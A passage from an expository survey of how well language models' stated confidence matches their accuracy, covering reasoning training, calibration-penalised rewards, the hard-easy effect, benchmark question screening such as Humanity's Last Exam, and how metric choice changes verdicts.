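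Chat models can get some of the same benefit from a prompt. When Yoon and colleagues put three examples of R1-Distill-Qwen's slow thinking before the question, the GLM-4 chat model's ECE on TriviaQA fell from 0.150 to 0.029. ECE fell less for the Qwen2.5 chat model (from 0.135 to 0.091) and the EXAONE chat model (from 0.118 to 0.096). Making reasoning models continue by adding "Wait," at the end of their chains did not reliably improve their calibration, so the kind of reasoning seems to matter more than the amount.

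### A majority that is right but small

Nakkiran and colleagues measured confidence by how often a model's sampled answers agreed, rather than by the confidence it stated. Base models were underconfident when they reasoned through the grade-school math problems of GSM8K, because their most common answer was nearly always right but made up well under 100% of the samples.

Suppose 30 of 50 chains of thought end in the right answer, 42, and the other 20 end in many different wrong numbers because of arithmetic slips. The confidence is the share of chains that agree on 42, which is 0.60. If most questions go like this, nearly all of the majority answers are right, and the model is underconfident by almost 40 percentage points. Chat models that reasoned step by step were also underconfident on GSM8K, but they were overconfident on competition-level mathematics, so "breaks calibration" can refer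 to either underconfidence or overconfidence.

The underconfidence depends on grading the majority answer. In this example, a single answer from the model is right 60% of the time, which matches the share of 0.60.

### How both findings can hold

Sampling agreement reflects a model's uncertainty about a question before any particular chain of thought has begun, whereas a confidence stated at the end applies to one answer, and the model can base it on how the reasoning went. Both measures can be informative even when they differ.

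A model might work through a problem 100 times and get it right 60 times. In 60 of the runs its checks succeed and it states 90% confidence, and 54 of those answers are right. In the other 40 its checks fail and it states 15%, and 6 of those are right. Its stated confidence is perfectly calibrated at both levels. If confidence were instead measured by how often the runs agree, the majority answer would get only 60%. Across a set of such problems the majority answer would always be right, so the same runs would show the model to be underconfident by 40 points.

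*CALIBER* (2026) makes the same distinction in its training method. The model states its confidence before thinking, as an estimate of whether it can solve the question, and again afterward, as an estimate of whether its answer is correct. Each estimate has its own training target.

The kind of reasoning also differed. Nakkiran and colleagues prompted base and chat models to reason, whereas Yoon and colleagues' gains came from slow-thinking models. The two papers disagree less about ordinary chains of thought than their titles suggest, since Yoon and colleagues also found no consistent benefit from them in chat models. Tian and colleagues had earlier found little benefit for GPT-3.5.

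This explanation fits the results, but testing it directly would require taking both readings from one reasoning model on the same questions. The main experiments in each paper take only one of the two readings, so we don't know how much of the difference comes from the reading and how much from the model.

Answer probability can be high after a model reasons because the reasoning usually contains the answer already, and the final tokens mostly copy it. In models that handle images as well as text, *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) found that a chain of thought raised answer probability whether or not the answer was right. A researcher who uses this measure may therefore call a model overconfident even when the percentage it would state is reasonable.

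### Where reasoning training helps, and where it harms

Zeng and colleagues compared models from successive stages of training. R1-Distill-Qwen was trained on long chains of thought generated by DeepSeek-R1, and Skywork-OR1 is R1-Distill-Qwen after further reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-R1 was also trained with reinforcement learning, and DeepSeek-V3 is the chat model closest to it. All the models reasoned step by step and then gave their confidence as a percentage. The mathematics problems come from AIME, an American competition. The last column shows how many times each model declined to answer questions from two factual sets, SimpleQA and FreshQA.

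| Model | AIME, accuracy | AIME, ECE | SimpleQA, accuracy | SimpleQA, ECE | Questions declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B (chat) | 10% | 0.752 | 5% | 0.623 | 2,492 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 66% | 0.240 | 7% | 0.702 | 76 |
| Skywork-OR1-32B | 51% | 0.183 | 7% | 0.624 | 63 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (chat) | 23% | 0.570 | 21% | 0.515 | 480 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 68% | 0.136 | 30% | 0.324 | 81 |

On mathematics, calibration improved a great deal, but much of the improvement came from accuracy. Adding accuracy and ECE, as for Leng and colleagues' models, gives an average stated confidence on AIME of about 85% for the Qwen chat model and about 90% for R1-Distill-Qwen. R1-Distill-Qwen therefore stated nearly the same confidence as the chat model but answered more questions correctly. Reinforcement learning changed stated confidence more, since Skywork's average was at most 70%. Skywork also had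 a higher AUROC, at 0.928, compared with 0.813 for R1-Distill-Qwen and 0.695 for the chat model.

On factual questions, learning from another model's reasoning made the smaller models less well calibrated. R1-Distill-Qwen almost stopped declining questions. When it attempted questions that the chat model had declined, it was right 3.7% of the time, with an ECE of 0.717. Reinforcement learning restored some of the lost calibration but not the tendency to say "I don't know". DeepSeek-R1, which is far larger than these models, was better calibrated than DeepSeek-V3 even on factual questions.

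Reasoning training doesn't always have this effect on refusals. Zeng and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which OpenAI's reasoning model o1 was better calibrated than the chat model GPT-4o on factual questions and declined to answer more of them.

Zeng and colleagues' findings genuinely conflict with Yoon and colleagues', because both teams tested the same chat model (Qwen2.5-32B) and reasoning model (R1-Distill-Qwen-32B) on factual questions and had them state their confidence. On Yoon and colleagues' TriviaQA questions, the reasoning model had the lower ECE, and by the same rough estimate its average confidence was about 8 points below the chat model's.

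Zeng and colleagues found the opposite. They calculated each model's ECE only on the questions it attempted, and the chat model skipped many, so the best comparison is on the factual questions that all three 32B models attempted. On those, the chat model and R1-Distill-Qwen were about equally accurate, but R1-Distill-Qwen had the higher ECE (0.640 against 0.591), so its average confidence was about 5 points higher. The disagreement may come from the questions. R1-Distill-Qwen answered 73% of TriviaQA correctly but only 7% of SimpleQA, and considering alternatives helps little when a model can't recall the right answer. The prompts also differed, since only Yoon and colleagues had the models reflect on their confidence and choose among labelled levels. Their experiment with the shortened chains suggests that the reflection mattered little, but nobody has tested both prompts on the same questions.

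### Does longer reasoning make models overconfident?

In *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested four reasoning models (o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking). The models' stated confidence was often above 85% even for wrong answers, and it rose with deeper reasoning, especially on questions the models got wrong.

Results on wrongly answered questions are weak evidence about calibration. In a set where every answer is wrong, the ECE equals the average confidence, so any rise in confidence raises it. A model that became more confident on all questions, and more accurate to match, would have a higher ECE on such a set but could be just as well calibrated overall.

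Mei and colleagues also tried a second pass, in which a model looked for flaws in the first chain of thought and then stated its confidence in the original answer. This improved calibration for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 but worsened it for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Later studies that vary the amount of reasoning have not found a consistent effect. Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, asked eleven models to estimate 400 statistics about health, personality and jobs, such as the share of Germans who are extremely conscientious. The models gave each estimate as a range that should contain the true value 95% of the time. The ranges did so only 9% to 44% of the time, depending on the model and its reasoning setting. More reasoning made the ranges somewhat wider, but across all the reasoning models it didn't significantly change how often they contained the true value.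 The choice of model mattered more. Claude Opus 4.5's ranges contained the true value 42.6% of the time, compared with 9.5% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 on multiple-choice questions at three levels of reasoning effort. The model's Brier score improved from 0.141 at low effort to 0.117 at the standard setting, but did not improve further at high effort, where it was 0.121.

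Some studies report that more reasoning makes calibration worse. Hobor and colleagues cite a study by Lacombe and colleagues in which larger reasoning budgets made accuracy fall sharply while confidence stayed high. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (Hiremath and Hiremath, 2026) claims in its subtitle that reasoning budgets "induce overconfidence", but its evidence is poor. The evidence comes from 47 trick questions and one small model, whose ECE *fell* from 0.104 to 0.015 as its budget grew from light to heavy. The paper also reports that the model's average confidence exceeded its accuracy by more than 0.25 at every budget, which is impossible with an ECE of 0.015.

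Models tend to be less confident on questions where their reasoning chains are longer. Zeng and colleagues found this on science questions, and *The Cost of Reasoning* found it for images. This is probably because hard questions take longer, so the pattern provides little evidence about what would happen if a model had to think longer about the same question.

### Why a reward for right answers leaves confidence free

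Developers often train reasoning models with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else. If the model also states its confidence, that number doesn't affect the reward, so a correct answer earns 1 whether the model says it is 99% sure or 20% sure.

The same reward discourages "I don't know". A guess with a 2% chance of being right earns 0.02 on average, while declining earns nothing. This may partly explain why the reasoning models in Zeng and colleagues' study answered almost everything, although R1-Distill-Qwen was itself trained only by imitation.

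Such a reward doesn't push the stated number up either. The final number depends on the model's starting point and on side effects of training. This may be why reinforcement learning seems to have lowered Skywork's confidence but left other models stating full confidence in every answer.

### A reward that honest confidence maximizes

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added a penalty based on the Brier score. If $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $q$ is the confidence that the model states, the reward is

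$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

An answer given with full confidence earns 1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong. A wrong answer given with no confidence earns 0.

Suppose the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, given everything the model can tell. The average reward is

$$p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2 \;=\; p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The squared difference on the right is smallest when $q = p$, so the model's average reward is highest when it states the true probability. With $p = 0.7$, the average reward is 0.49 if the model states 70%, 0.45 if it states 50% and 0.40 if it states 100%.

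A model that states its true chance of being right, $p$, has an expected reward of $p^2$. This grows with $p$, so the model also does best to give the answer most likely to be right. A model rewarded only for calibration could get a perfect score by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. Under the combined reward, that response earns 0, less than an honest attempt with any chance of success.

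Log loss also rewards stating true probabilities, but it can't replace the Brier penalty because its penalties have no upper limit. Suppose the best available answer has a 30% chance of being right. A model that gives it and states 30% confidence would score, on average, 0.30 for correctness minus 0.61 for log loss, or −0.31. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would score 0, so training would favour it.

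Damani and colleagues used the reward to train the base model Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs so that the model often had to answer without enough information. They then tested the model on HotpotQA and six other question sets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

| | HotpotQA, accuracy | HotpotQA, ECE | Other six sets, accuracy | Other six sets, ECE |
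|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward with the calibration penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

When the model was trained only for right answers, its ECE equaled its share of wrong answers on both HotpotQA and the other sets, so it must have stated nearly 100% confidence almost every time. Its AUROC of 0.50 shows that its stated confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. The calibration penalty raised the AUROC to 0.69 on HotpotQA and 0.68 elsewhere, but lowered accuracy by about one point on the task the model was trained for.

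Damani and colleagues write that ordinary reinforcement learning hurts calibration. It did so on the datasets other than HotpotQA, where accuracy barely changed and the model became more certain. On HotpotQA, calibration improved because accuracy rose, and the expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.53 to 0.37.

The penalized model also learned to write an analysis of its uncertainty before stating its confidence, but most of the improvement in calibration came from the reward. Without the analysis, its ECE on HotpotQA was 0.09. When the researchers asked the model trained only to answer correctly to write the same analysis, its ECE was still 0.34. Yoon and colleagues also found that reasoning about confidence contributed little by itself.

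### How far the training carries over

Researchers trained other language models to express calibrated confidence before they did so with reasoning models. In *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022), Lin, Hilton and Evans fine-tuned GPT-3 to state its confidence in its answers to arithmetic questions. For each type of question, the target confidence was the share GPT-3 answered correctly. After training on addition and subtraction, the model remained moderately well calibrated on multiplication, division and questions with several correct answers, which showed that the skill could transfer, though only within arithmetic.

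Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, used a wider range of questions. They fine-tuned open models to judge whether an answer was correct and used the probability of that judgement as the confidence, much as in P(True). Fine-tuning on about a thousand graded answers was enough to beat methods without training, and the estimates remained reliable on new subjects and question formats.

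The benefit of the calibration penalty carries over only partly to unfamiliar datasets. The ECE of 0.21 on Damani and colleagues' other six datasets is much lower than after ordinary training, but still large. On unfamiliar datasets, the model also gave high confidence to contradictory answers, so its total confidence across answers to one question could exceed 100%.

Training on mathematics gave a similar pattern. The penalty lowered the ECE from 0.26 to 0.10 on mathematics, and from 0.49 to 0.25 on other subjects. Fine-tuning the model first on 500 examples of uncertainty analysis lowered the ECE on other subjects further, to 0.18, but also reduced accuracy on those subjects from 50.9% to 43.8%.

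Two studies from October 2026 retested the method. One of them, *Test-time Calibration Learning for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026), applied it to Qwen3-8B using mathematics problems. The model became well calibrated on another mathematics test but stayed poorly calibrated on factual questions.

Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, trained three models on mathematics, and found lower calibration error in all three but also some loss of accuracy:

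| Model | Mathematics: accuracy without and with the penalty | Mathematics: ECE | Other subjects: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.9%, 54.8% | 0.40, 0.22 | 0.50, 0.20 |
| Qwen3-8B | 66.6%, 66.0% | 0.32, 0.16 | 0.48, 0.22 |
| Llama-8B, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 59.5%, 52.1% | 0.35, 0.29 | 0.53, 0.28 |

Llama's loss of seven points is consistent with the formula, which identifies the behaviour that earns the most but doesn't guarantee that limited training will produce it.

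Lee and Lee's own method also has the model state its confidence in its reasoning. If the answer is right, the reward falls when this number differs from the model's confidence in the answer. If the answer is wrong, the reward falls when this number is high. This recovered some of the accuracy and brought the ECE on other subjects down to between 0.16 and 0.19. But with the extra penalties, a model no longer earns the highest average reward by stating its true chance of being right. If both penalties had a weight of 1, a model with a 70% chance of being right would earn the most by stating about 58%. Lowering stated confidence helps a model that would otherwise be overconfident, which may partly explain the better results on unfamiliar subjects, but it would harm a model that was already calibrated.

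Supervised training can also make answer probabilities more reliable after reinforcement learning. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on seven tasks and on judging its own answers to them. The average ECE fell from 0.163 to 0.034, and the AUROC rose from 0.806 to 0.879. Further reinforcement learning or DPO on the same data made the confidence less reliable, as the earlier account of post-training predicts. The tests covered the same seven tasks as the training, so they don't show whether the improvement would carry over to other tasks.

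### Leading models in 2026

ConfidenceBench is an independent test of 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which have all since released newer models. Its 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions cover spatial puzzles, exact calculations, particular words in well-known books, and facts that a model has no way of knowing, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. The models state their confidence as a percentage, and the main measure is the Brier score.

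Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, both with a Brier score of 0.103. Someone who guessed at random and always stated 25% would get 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a smaller and cheaper model, scored 0.367. Within each generation the larger model did better, but some newer models did worse than older ones.

Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four kinds of question. On the unknowable ones, the better models usually stated 25% confidence, although they guessed right considerably more often than that. The human volunteer, who had internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105. The test had only 50 questions of each kind and one volunteer, so it can't establish whether models are better calibrated than people.

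The same Claude model looks overconfident on a different test. *Cross-Lingual Reusability of LLM Pipelines* (2026) reports that GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash all averaged above 0.91 confidence in their wrong answers, and calls all three poorly calibrated. High confidence in wrong answers makes errors harder to catch, but, as with Chen and colleagues' results, it doesn't establish overconfidence on its own.

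Developers' own reports may cover abstention, which is related to calibration but distinct from it. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 declined factual questions less often than Mythos 5 when it had to answer from memory. It gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score was slightly lower. A model that answers more questions may be more confident, or it may be willing to answer at a lower confidence. Distinguishing the two would require comparing its confidence with its accuracy.

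## How the choice of questions changes the verdict

Tian and colleagues found that GPT-4's stated confidence was almost perfectly calibrated on trivia but much too high on questions about common misconceptions. The verdict often changes like this because a model's accuracy usually varies more between tests than its confidence does.

### The hard-easy effect

Psychologists encountered this problem first in studies of people. In 1977 Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff reported that people were most overconfident on difficult questions and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern now known as the hard-easy effect.

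Suppose a model states 75% confidence in every answer. On an easy set it gets 90% right, so it is underconfident by 15 percentage points. On a hard set it gets 40% right, so it is overconfident by 35 points. If a researcher mixes 70 of the easy questions with 30 of the hard ones, the model gets 63 easy questions and 12 hard ones right, or 75 out of 100, and its expected calibration error (ECE) is zero. The researcher can get any of these three verdicts on the same model by changing only the questions.

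A model that never varies its confidence is an extreme case, but the effect also appears in a model that makes the best possible use of imperfect information. Take equal numbers of questions that the model gets right 90% and 40% of the time, and suppose it recognizes which kind it is facing in 80% of cases. When a question looks easy, its chance of being right is

$$0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.4 = 0.80$$

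and when a question looks hard, it is $0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.4 = 0.50$. The model states exactly these numbers, so it is perfectly calibrated on the whole collection. But on the easy questions its average confidence is 74%, because it mistakes a fifth of them for hard ones, and its accuracy is 90%. On the hard questions its average confidence is 56% and its accuracy is 40%. A researcher who tested it only on the hard half would report 16 points of overconfidence.

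So noise in a model's estimates of difficulty is enough to produce the hard-easy effect, even if the model isn't overconfident in general. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) provides some evidence of such noise. In this field experiment with a graduate economics exam, models could identify the hardest tasks as hard, but their difficulty ratings for the rest barely matched how well they did.

Psychologists have long disagreed about how much of the effect in humans is real. Peter Juslin argued in 1993 that people are well calibrated when researchers draw questions at random from a natural environment instead of picking tricky ones. In 2000, Juslin and two colleagues pointed out that because overconfidence is confidence minus accuracy, questions that people do badly on by chance count as harder and also show more overconfidence. After they corrected for this, and for the limited room for upward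 error when confidence is near 100%, the effect almost vanished.

### Eleven models and six sets of questions

Michael and colleagues looked for the effect in language models. They preregistered the study, committing to an analysis plan in advance, and tested five reasoning models and six chat models, including o3, DeepSeek-R1, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o. The models reasoned briefly before stating their confidence, except on HaluEval, where they only judged an answer they were given. To compare all models on the same questions, the researchers kept only those that every model had answered in a usable form, which cut the law-school logic problems from 230 to 86.

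On average the models stated 88% confidence in their favoured answer and were right 79% of the time. The averages over the 11 models for each set vary a great deal:

| Question set | Task | Accuracy | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | Science trivia, four options | 96% | 91% |
| SAT-EN | Questions about a reading passage, four options | 94% | 82% |
| BoolQ | True-or-false trivia | 82% | 92% |
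| LSAT-AR | Logic problems for law-school applicants, five options | 59% | 84% |
| LifeEval | Predicting a person's age at death | 53% | 61% |
| HaluEval | Judging a supplied answer, about half of them false | 52% | 69% |

The models were underconfident on the two easiest sets and overconfident on the rest. The headline gap of nine points therefore depends on the mix. BoolQ supplies about 40% of the questions, and if each set counted equally, the gap would be seven points. (Weighting the sets by their number of questions gives about 81% confidence and 72% accuracy, which is lower than the published averages but leaves the same gap.)

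The rows differ in method as well as difficulty. For SciQ, SAT-EN and LSAT-AR, the prompt asked for a probability for every option, which tends to lower confidence in the favourite. For BoolQ, it asked for a single number. This may partly explain why BoolQ produced overconfidence at 82% accuracy while SAT-EN produced so much underconfidence. In HaluEval, the models were given answers and told that the answers were their own, which by itself can raise confidence. "Accuracy" there is the share of supplied answers that were true.

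The LSAT-AR average also isn't representative of any of the models. DeepSeek-R1, o3 and both Gemini models got 95 to 97% of these problems right, while the other seven got 29 to 45%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's confidence was within two points of its accuracy, and o3 was underconfident by 15 points. GPT-4o was right 36% of the time but stated 86% confidence. How hard a set of questions is depends on the model, so the same 86 problems can make one model look underconfident and another overconfident.

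### Setting difficulty with a life table

Michael and colleagues built LifeEval to vary difficulty while keeping the task the same. Each question gives a person's sex and an age they have already reached. The model guesses the person's age at death and gives the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The questions range from hard, such as guessing within one year for a man who has reached 25, to easy, such as guessing within 20 years for a man who has reached 80.

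Nobody has to wait for an outcome, because the US Social Security Administration publishes the chance of dying at each age. Let $q_i$ be the chance that a person of the given sex who reaches age $i$ dies at that age. For someone who has reached age $a$, a guess of $k$ with a margin of $r$ years is right with probability

$$p = \sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r} S_i\, q_i, \qquad S_i = \prod_{j=a}^{i-1} (1-q_j)$$

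where $S_i$ is the chance of surviving to age $i$. The researchers compared the stated confidence with this probability. They also calculated the probability for the best possible guess and used it to define how hard the question was, so the measure of difficulty doesn't depend on how well any model did. This avoids the arithmetical trap that Juslin and colleagues described.

The best possible guesses would have been right 56.8% of the time on average, and most models came within four points of that. But the models were overconfident with a margin of one year, stating 34.2% confidence when the true probability was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years they were underconfident, stating 80.5% when the true probability was 92.0%.

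Reasoning models did much better than chat models, with a mean ECE of 0.037 against 0.150. On average, their overconfidence also rose less as the questions got harder. The slope of this rise is 0 if confidence falls exactly as fast as the true probability, and near 1 if confidence hardly changes. The average slope was 0.168 for reasoning models and 0.732 for chat models. DeepSeek-R1's slope was 0.053. Claude Haiku 3's was 0.996, so it was about equally confident whether it had a margin of one year or 20.

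This result is harder to dismiss as noise than the differences between the six sets, because the question includes the margin. A model doesn't need subtle self-knowledge to recognize that a margin of one year is narrower than a margin of 20.

Some models may have done well by remembering the table. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4 check all the models' written reasoning for signs of specific values from it. It found strong evidence in about 71% of the responses from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and 50% of those from o3, but in none from GPT-4o or Claude Haiku 3. Memory can't explain all the results, though. Claude Sonnet 3.7 showed strong evidence in one response out of 751, and its ECE on the 692 responses with no sign of the table was 0.037, compared with 0.084 for GPT-4o on a similar number. The hard-easy effect also remained in responses with no sign of the table.

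### Keeping only the questions a model missed

Test designers often want questions that current models can't answer, and the easiest way to find them is to try candidate questions on those models and keep the ones they get wrong. This can make a calibrated model look very overconfident. Suppose a model answers 100 questions with 80% confidence in each answer and gets 80 right, so it is well calibrated on the full set. A designer then discards the 80 questions it got right and publishes the other 20 as a hard test. The model was 80% confident in each of those 20 answers and got none right, so on this test it appears overconfident by 80 percentage points.

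Better calibration could not have prevented this apparent overconfidence, because the designer used the answer key to select questions the model had answered wrongly. A well-calibrated model gets about one in five answers wrong at 80% confidence, and nothing available to the model indicated which ones.

The filter has less effect on a model that wasn't used for the screening. Suppose a second model is also right 80% of the time with 80% confidence. If its mistakes are unrelated to the first model's, it will get 16 of the 20 questions right and still look perfectly calibrated. If it makes the same mistakes, it will get none right. Real models fall in between, because they are trained on much of the same text and many of the same questions are hard for them. As models change, their mistakes should overlap less with those of the screening models. A low score is then due mostly to the difficulty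 of the questions, which a model's confidence might reflect, and less to the questions having been selected because earlier models got them wrong.

### Humanity's Last Exam

The best-known test built this way is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-written questions from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) report in *Humanity's Last Exam* that contributors had to try each question on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 before submitting it, and on two more OpenAI models if it had no image. They could submit a question with a short exact answer only if every model got it wrong. On a multiple-choice question, one model could answer correctly, to allow for a lucky guess.

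The organizers then asked models for an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100%. They reported root-mean-square calibration error, which is similar to ECE but gives more weight to large gaps between confidence and accuracy.

| Model | Used in screening | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 2.7% | 89 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yes | 4.1% | 84 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Yes | 4.6% | 88 |
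| o1 | Yes | 8.0% | 83 |
| Grok 2 | No | 3.0% | 87 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | No | 6.6% | 82 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (text questions only) | No | 8.5% | 73 |
| o3-mini (text questions only) | No | 13.4% | 80 |

The first four models have low accuracy largely because of how the questions were filtered. They get some right mainly because their answers vary from one run to the next. Their calibration errors are therefore poor evidence of how well calibrated they would be on unfiltered questions.

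Selection probably can't explain all of these errors. Contributors logged over 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions, or 19%, got through. A calibrated model that missed those 19% was right at most 81% of the time, so its confidence over all the attempts averaged at most 81%. Its average confidence on the questions that got through would be lower still, unless it stated the same confidence every time, because a calibrated model is wrong more often when it is less confident. For example, if it stated 95% on seven questions in ten and 50% on the rest, its confidence on the ones it missed would average just 59%. The four screening models had errors of 83 to 89. This check is rough, because expert reviewers later chose the final questions from the 13,000, but it suggests that the models were overconfident even before the filter.

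Grok 2's results support the same conclusion. It wasn't used to screen the questions, but it did about as badly as the models that were. It may have made the same mistakes as those models, or its confidence may not have reflected how hard the questions were.

Phan and colleagues treat the high calibration errors as a sign of hallucination. Kalai and colleagues object that calibration error doesn't measure hallucination. A model that made up every answer and stated 0% confidence each time would have a calibration error of zero.

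### Newer models and faulty answers

Models released since then have done better. *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?* (Han, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that o3 and o4-mini had much lower calibration errors on the exam than their predecessors. On Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard in late 2026, calibration errors range from 20 to 89. The most accurate entry gets 54.8% right with an error of 39. Among models from earlier in the year, GPT-5.4 Pro gets 44.3% right with an error of 38, and Claude Opus 4.7 gets 36.2% right with an error of 47.

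Some of this improvement comes from higher accuracy alone. If a model always claimed certainty, raising its accuracy from 3% to 55% would cut its calibration error from 97 to 45 points. By late 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 was correctly answering 80% of HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions from the exam. At that accuracy, a model can't be overconfident by more than 20 points on average.

But the difficulty of the questions doesn't fully determine calibration error. The entries in second and third place on Scale Labs' leaderboard have almost identical accuracy, 46.50% and 46.44%, but calibration errors of 20 and 51. Since the questions are the same and the accuracy is nearly the same, the difference must come from the models' stated confidence. The error of 51 is close to the 54 that the model would get if its stated confidence were always 100%.

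Errors in the answer key also make models look overconfident. If the key is wrong, a model that gives the right answer with 95% confidence is scored as confidently wrong. Screening out questions that models answer correctly makes these errors a larger share of the test. Suppose 50 of 1,000 submitted questions have a wrong key, and models correctly answer 80% of the other 950. Screening removes 760 of the sound questions and leaves 190, but it keeps nearly all of the 50 faulty ones, because a model's answer matches a wrong key only if the model makes the same mistake. The share of faulty questions rises from 5% to about 21%.

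Phan and colleagues estimate that experts disagree with 15.4% of the public answers, and with about 18% in a sample from biology, chemistry and health. Reviewers didn't have to verify a solution fully if that would take more than five minutes. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 99 of the physics questions closely and found 16 reference answers that were incorrect or physically impossible.

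Correcting such errors changes the calibration results. In *HLE-Verified* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on the full exam rose from 40% to 48% after corrections, and its calibration error fell from 56 to 49. On the revised questions alone, accuracy rose from 19% to 49% and the error fell from 74 to 45. In both cases the error fell by about as much as accuracy rose, which suggests that the model's confidence barely changed and that most of the gain came from better grading. The error of 49 on the full exam is still large, so faulty questions explain only part of Gemini 3 Pro's measured overconfidence.

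### SimpleQA

SimpleQA's designers also used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o to screen their questions, so a high calibration error for either model partly reflects that screening. Zeng and colleagues' results are better evidence because they come from models outside those two families.

Adding accuracy and ECE, as before, gives DeepSeek-R1 an average confidence of about 82% on competition mathematics and 62% on SimpleQA. Its confidence was therefore about 20 points lower on SimpleQA, but its accuracy was 38 points lower. The hard-easy effect thus also appears in a model that the screening didn't target.

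### Questions about the future

Unlike an exam question, a forecasting question has no known answer if the model makes its prediction before the event. The designer therefore can't keep only the questions the model will miss, and the model can't have memorized the outcome. Some of the uncertainty also comes from the event itself, so even a forecaster who knows everything there is to know about a close election should say something near 50%.

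In an early informal test, GPT-4 gave probabilities for 5,000 questions from Manifold, a prediction market where users bet on events of their own choosing. All the questions were resolved after January 2022, the stated end of the model's training data. GPT-4's forecasts were too extreme. Events it gave a 20% chance happened 35 to 40% of the time, and events it gave an 80% chance happened 60 to 75% of the time. Both errors show overconfidence, because a 20% chance of "yes" is 80% confidence in "no".

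Calibration depended on the choice of questions in this test too. GPT-4 was well calibrated on sports but very badly calibrated on questions about users' personal lives, such as whether the person asking would have taken a certain charity pledge by 1 July. An outsider has almost no information for answering such a question, and the prompt required a probability for every question, so the model couldn't decline. Because the test was retrospective, post-training could also have exposed the model to some later news, and the testers couldn't rule this out. The result concerns one model from several generations ago, so it is now of historical interest.

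LifeEval provides more recent evidence on one kind of forecasting. A model cannot learn from its training text when an unnamed 25-year-old will die, but death rates by age are well documented, and the 2025 reasoning models turned them into probabilities with an average error of under four percentage points. Elections and product launches have no such published rates, so a forecaster has to decide which past events are comparable and how much weight to give the latest news, and LifeEval tests neither skill.

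### The same questions in other languages

Translation offers another way to change difficulty while keeping the content fixed. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, tested three small open models on versions of MMLU in 42 languages. Some were low-resource languages, which have little text available for training. The researchers used the probabilities of the answer options as the confidence, and compared each base model with versions they had fine-tuned on instructions in high-resource languages. These are the averages over all the languages for one of the instruction datasets:

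| Model | Base: accuracy, ECE | Fine-tuned: accuracy, ECE | Fine-tuned with label smoothing: accuracy, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 32.6%, 0.051 | 37.2%, 0.317 | 37.0%, 0.044 |
| Mistral 7B | 35.4%, 0.041 | 37.2%, 0.053 | 37.4%, 0.043 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.1%, 0.023 | 43.9%, 0.071 | 43.8%, 0.032 |

The base models had low accuracy on these questions but were still fairly well calibrated, so low accuracy doesn't always bring overconfidence. Fine-tuning then raised confidence more than it raised accuracy. In Yoruba, which was absent from the fine-tuning data, confidence rose even though accuracy didn't change. The model had apparently learned from the other languages to be more confident in general.

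Label smoothing prevented most of the damage without needing any examples in the low-resource languages. It trains the model to give the correct token a probability of roughly 0.9 instead of 1 and to spread the remainder over the alternatives.

Huang and colleagues describe the loss of calibration as consistent across languages, but the results of their second test, which is harder and has up to ten options in 29 languages, are less clear. On that test, fine-tuning Mistral lowered its average ECE from 0.150 to about 0.13. The largest model had 8 billion parameters, and the study measured only answer probabilities. If a Yoruba speaker asks a leading chatbot how sure it is, the percentage it states could be better or worse calibrated than these results suggest.

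## How the choice of metric changes the verdict

Two teams can test the same model on the same questions, measure its confidence in the same way, and still disagree about whether it is overconfident. They may grade the answers differently, or use different metrics to reduce hundreds of confidence scores and grades to one number.

### Opposite verdicts on the same answers

Take a model that gives half of its answers with 60% confidence and gets 80% of those right. It gives the other half with 90% confidence and gets 70% of those right. Its average confidence and its accuracy are both 75%, so a study that reported only the difference between them would find no overconfidence. But its expected calibration error (ECE) is

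$$0.5 \times |0.80 - 0.60| + 0.5 \times |0.70 - 0.90| = 0.20$$

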